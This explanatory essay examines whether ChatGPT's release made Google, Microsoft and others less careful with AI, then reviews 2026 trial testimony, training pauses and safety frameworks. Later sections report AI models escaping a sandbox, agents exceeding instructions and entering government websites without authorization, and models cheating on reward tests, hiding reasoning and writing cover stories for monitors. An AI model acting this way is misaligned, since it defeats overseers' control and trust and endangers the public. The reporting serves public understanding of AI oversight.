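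The fear that AI might escape human control is almost absent. Bloomberg reported that when Google's managers discussed ethics in public, they tended to talk about a hypothetical all-powerful technology rather than everyday harms. Some critics considered such talk a form of marketing.

The joint safety board is a partial exception, because Microsoft says the companies created it with "AI safety and alignment" in mind. Alignment means making an AI system do what its makers intend. If Microsoft went around the board, it skipped a check meant partly for the larger danger. But the known result was a chatbot that insulted people, so the reporting supports the claim about inaccuracy and bias in Weise and Metz's newsletter far better than the article's phrase about machines turning on their creators.

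### Before and after ChatGPT

The article attributes the loss of caution to ChatGPT, so the order of events matters.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About May 2022 | Microsoft employees write warnings about a planned chatbot |
| Summer 2022 | Microsoft tests OpenAI's model for risks; Nadella pushes every product team to adopt AI |
| October 2022 | Microsoft moves most of its ethics and society team elsewhere |
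| 23 November 2022 | A user complains about hostile replies from Microsoft's chatbot |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's review council meets; Gennai suggests a lower bar for fairness |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft previews the new Bing |
| March 2023 | Microsoft dismisses the rest of the ethics team; Schillace sends his email; Google opens Bard to some users |

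The dates at Google fit the article's account well. The company had held back its chatbots for years, and within weeks of ChatGPT's release its executives were asking reviewers to hurry. Timnit Gebru's explanation in the Post fits too. She thought Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT might have supplied one by threatening its core business. On this view, Google's tolerance for harm to the public may never have changed much, but waiting had become riskier for its business.

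ChatGPT cannot have caused Microsoft's planned chatbot, the staff warnings, the breakup of most of the ethics team or the apparent test in India, because they all came before its release on 30 November 2022. A race might have caused them. Microsoft had been trying to catch Google since at least 2019, and members of the ethics team told Platformer that leaders lost interest in long-term thinking as they tried to ship AI tools faster than rivals. The model itself is another likely cause. Nadella decided over the summer that OpenAI's technology was ready, and an executive astonished by a new model may hurry even without competitors.

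ChatGPT could still have made Microsoft hurry more. Business Today (2023) cites a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing. But evidence that ChatGPT weakened Microsoft's checks would have to include a test that the company planned before November 2022 and then dropped, and no such test is publicly known.

### Corn's reading and the reporters' wording

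The record contradicts Corn's view that the companies had stopped seeing any need for guardrails. Google kept its 100 percent threshold for child safety and released Bard to a limited group with disclaimers. Microsoft later reported that its responsible AI staff grew from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. Even the critics inside these companies said the guardrails were too weak or came too late, not that the companies saw no need for them.

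The reporters write that worries were "not ignored" but "shunted aside", which accurately describes the Bard launch. Two reviewers objected in writing, their superior changed the document, and the launch went ahead. The description is too mild for the Indian test, if Microsoft did proceed without clearance, and too strong for what is known about Meta.

On 6 December 2023, the day after the article appeared, Google demonstrated Gemini Ultra, its most powerful model, before finishing its customary safety tests, as Weise and Metz noted in their newsletter. It promised to release the model early the next year. This gives some support to both readings. Announcing a product before testing is finished puts pressure on the testers, because a bad result would mean breaking a public promise. But Google did delay the release, and a company that saw no need for guardrails would have had less reason to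 wait, unless the model was unfinished in other ways.

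## How does the account look three years later?

### Pichai's explanation

Sundar Pichai discussed these events in two long interviews in 2026. In April he said on a podcast that Google "even conceived the product, which is ChatGPT", in the form of LaMDA. But the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic at a level", he said, and Google had "a higher bar, maybe" for what it released. According to PPC Land, a trade site for online marketers, he attributed that standard to Google's years of measuring the quality of its search results.

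This agrees with the Times article's premise that Google had the technology and held it back. It also suits Google, because it leaves out the less flattering reasons for waiting that reporters found in 2023, such as the threat to search advertising and the legal risk.

Google's models also lacked enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to LatestLY's *Sundar Pichai Defends Google's AI Strategy, Says Product Safety Prioritised Over Speed*. That is probably true, and it means part of the delay came from unfinished work rather than high standards. LatestLY also reports that Pichai said the rapid rollout came once the technology was good enough. This is hard to reconcile with what Google said in 2023, when it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, or with Jen Gennai telling her reviewers to expect a lower score on fairness. LatestLY rates its own story three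 out of five for reliability, so Pichai may have put it more carefully.

In the second interview, in May, Pichai said that when ChatGPT came out, Google had the technology but was not organized to move fast enough, according to PPC Land (2026). He then merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, a step he compared to making one department out of Stanford and MIT. He also put search under a single leader and began running weekly AI product reviews himself. Anything Google shipped to users had to go through these reviews. He wanted faster decisions because he thinks that, in most cases, deciding quickly matters more than which decision is made.

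The Times reporters described leaders who set a new course and pulled their employees along, and Pichai describes much the same thing approvingly. A weekly review by the chief executive provides some check, and probably has more power to stop a product than an ethics team ever had. But Pichai had been pushing hard to release the company's AI, so he was not a neutral reviewer.

Pichai came closest to the article's argument when he talked about "AI slop", the low-quality AI-generated material that now fills much of the web. He blamed it partly on competition, which gives companies a reason to publish before they settle on quality standards. The same reasoning applies to Bard, though he was not talking about it.

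Pichai disagrees with the article about what alarmed Google. He said in April that ChatGPT was "a little bit of a buried launch" and that the signal that mattered came from programming, where engineers could see more clearly how much each GPT model improved on the last. But Google's code red in December 2022 suggests that the chatbot alarmed the company quickly. Pichai may have been remembering what convinced him that the models would keep getting better, rather than what alarmed Google.

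### Evidence from the OpenAI trial

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued Altman, Brockman, the company and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Witnesses testified under oath and opposing lawyers could question them, so their evidence is better than most of what reporters had in 2023. Musk also founded a competitor, xAI, and gains if OpenAI looks reckless.

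Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in court that Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, AIChief reported. The New Yorker and Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI had already reported this. Campbell said the model itself posed no significant risk, but she wanted companies to get used to following their safety processes before the technology became more powerful. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she also said that in her opinion OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

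Two former OpenAI directors said the board had no chance to weigh in on ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who said the directors learned of the launch from social media, testified that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to the Daily Journal. Natasha McCauley joined in 2018, when she believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reported. She told the court the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" in what they were hearing, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner and McCauley left the board after losing their fight with Altman,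 so they have reason to be harsh about him.

The Times article is mostly about three large companies that became less careful in response to ChatGPT. The testimony suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to be able to override commercial pressure, was one of the weakest checks.

The exhibits also show how much money was at stake. In January 2023, a few weeks before the new Bing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion in OpenAI, GeekWire reported. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero. After OpenAI's board fired Altman that November, Nadella objected to two candidates for board seats because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. A candidate he had suggested later joined. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked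 for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. Even so, Microsoft had some say in who would supervise a company from which it expected a large return.

Other emails from the case show that Microsoft was partly afraid of losing out to Amazon's cloud business, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. The emails make Microsoft's bet easier to understand, because its clearest gains in 2023 came in cloud computing, where Amazon is a larger rival than Google, the company Microsoft is usually said to have been chasing.

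### A different set of leaders

In December 2025, three years after Google's code red, OpenAI declared its own. Google had released its Gemini 3 model in November, and Altman told his staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI had started the rush and was now trying to catch up, so being first to market had not kept it ahead. Google's leaders didn't relax either. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026).

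Anthropic has become a leading competitor and sold shares on the stock market for the first time in November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the American companies with frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are rarely more than a few months apart. Pichai similarly says that computing power is so scarce that no laboratory can get far ahead. If a lead lasts only a few months, being first should be worth less than the executives thought in 2023, but the companies seem to treat each month as more valuable.

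The dangers have changed too since 2023, when there was little evidence that companies had set aside a fear of machines turning on their makers. In 2026 that fear is about events that have happened. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it during training or testing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) also attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to unreleased AI. The 2022 reviews took place before a product's release, which would have been too late to prevent either incident.

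### Pressure on caution since 2023

In January 2023 The Washington Post reported that employees at Google and Meta were urging their companies to move faster. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and they asked for the freedom to raise concerns in public without retaliation.

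By the summer of 2026 the worried employees were no longer a small group. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 people who work at frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. When the people who run the research say they can't slow down alone, that is better evidence of a race than most of what the Times had, although it also gives them an excuse not to slow down.

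In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's November 2026 article *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Competition makes this kind of commitment the hardest to keep, because it binds a company whatever its rivals do.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. The models have learned to cheat on the tests that reward them, and the most advanced sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

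These interviews, like the Times's 80, can show that there is an argument, but not how many employees take each side. A fear about what executives will do is also weaker evidence than a record of what they did, such as the changed document in the Bard review. So far, the companies have held these models back. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

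### Pauses and delays

OpenAI has stopped training its most advanced models at least twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after the escape from the sandbox. OpenAI paused again in September, after disclosing that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and in some cases entered government websites without authorization. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

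A week later OpenAI delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In March 2023 two Google reviewers had tried to stop Bard and failed. At OpenAI, at least by the company's own account, the researchers' concerns did delay a release. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it had good reason to look responsible, but delaying a finished model hurts a company commercially whatever its motive.

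Anthropic's delay is different because no accident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, contains the key passage of Amodei's announcement. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

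One reader asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Neither reader can know, but Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee, and they would be in a better position to tell.

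Even a real delay may not slow AI down much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run starting in January can presumably use better methods than one started in November.

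The forecasters expect more from another of Amodei's measures. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. They estimate that if this rule stayed in force throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would increase the delays to about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty. They also measure only time, while Anthropic's stated aims were security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could be worth more than three days.

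### Rules that companies set for themselves

In 2022 none of these companies had published a framework saying which dangerous abilities it would test its most capable models for and what it would do if it found them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The frameworks cover dangers that the older product reviews mostly ignored, such as help building biological weapons, and outsiders can hold a company to what it has written. But a company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February. Its delay in November was voluntary, and it can choose not to delay next time.

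In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also raise standards through a "race to the top", in which good practices attract talented people and rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland disagrees and wants a pause as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

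On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that without shared rules the careful companies would fall behind.

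They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always divides its probability equally among ten words, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. They don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

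The earlier example of companies A and B shows why those gaps matter. In it, a short review was worth 1 point more than a full one, whatever the other company did. A fine of more than 1 point for cutting a review short would make the full review the better choice for both. If inspectors caught only half of the short reviews, the fine would have to be more than 2 points. Amodei's race to the top would work in the same way if a reputation for care were worth more than 1 point. Under an agreement with no inspectors and no fine, a short review would still be the better choice, unless the companies had other reasons to keep their word. Amodei's proposed law would come closer to changing that incentive, because it would require outside testing and let the government block a dangerous model.

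### The case for early release

The Times article treats the rush to release chatbots as a loss of caution. OpenAI has long argued that releasing a system early is a way of being careful, because its makers can't foresee everything that will go wrong. Bing's chatbot is a good example. One user's complaint in November 2022 changed little, but Microsoft acted within days once many people had tried the product.

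Early release also showed the public and governments what the technology could do while it was still fairly weak. If Google had continued to keep LaMDA private, few people outside the company would have known how good such programs were becoming. Nadella told the court that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had given millions of people AI tools. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains its proposal for limits, adds that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The argument for early release has some force in late 2026, because the strongest models are now inside the companies, outsiders learn about them partly from leaks, and some insiders want to keep future ones there for good. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

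Critics can reply that the public did the testing without agreeing to it, and that the companies learned from false answers that harmed the people who believed them. A smaller trial might have taught the companies nearly as much. The November 2022 complaint seems to have come from such a trial in India, and it described the fault that embarrassed Microsoft three months later. Microsoft had the information but apparently acted only after bad publicity. That is a reason to want outside scrutiny, but it hardly justifies skipping the safety board.

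ChatGPT's release also pushed other companies to move faster. Pichai says Google's yearly capital spending has grown from $30 billion to about $180 billion. Much of that growth is a response to real demand, but the public lost some of the time it had gained to get used to AI because progress sped up.

Early release works best for faults that a company can fix afterwards, as Microsoft did with Bing. It is less useful for openly released models, which nobody can recall, and it comes too late to catch a model that breaks out of its sandbox during training. For such models, evaluators inside the company could provide much of the scrutiny that the public gave the chatbots of 2022, if they are free to publish what they find.
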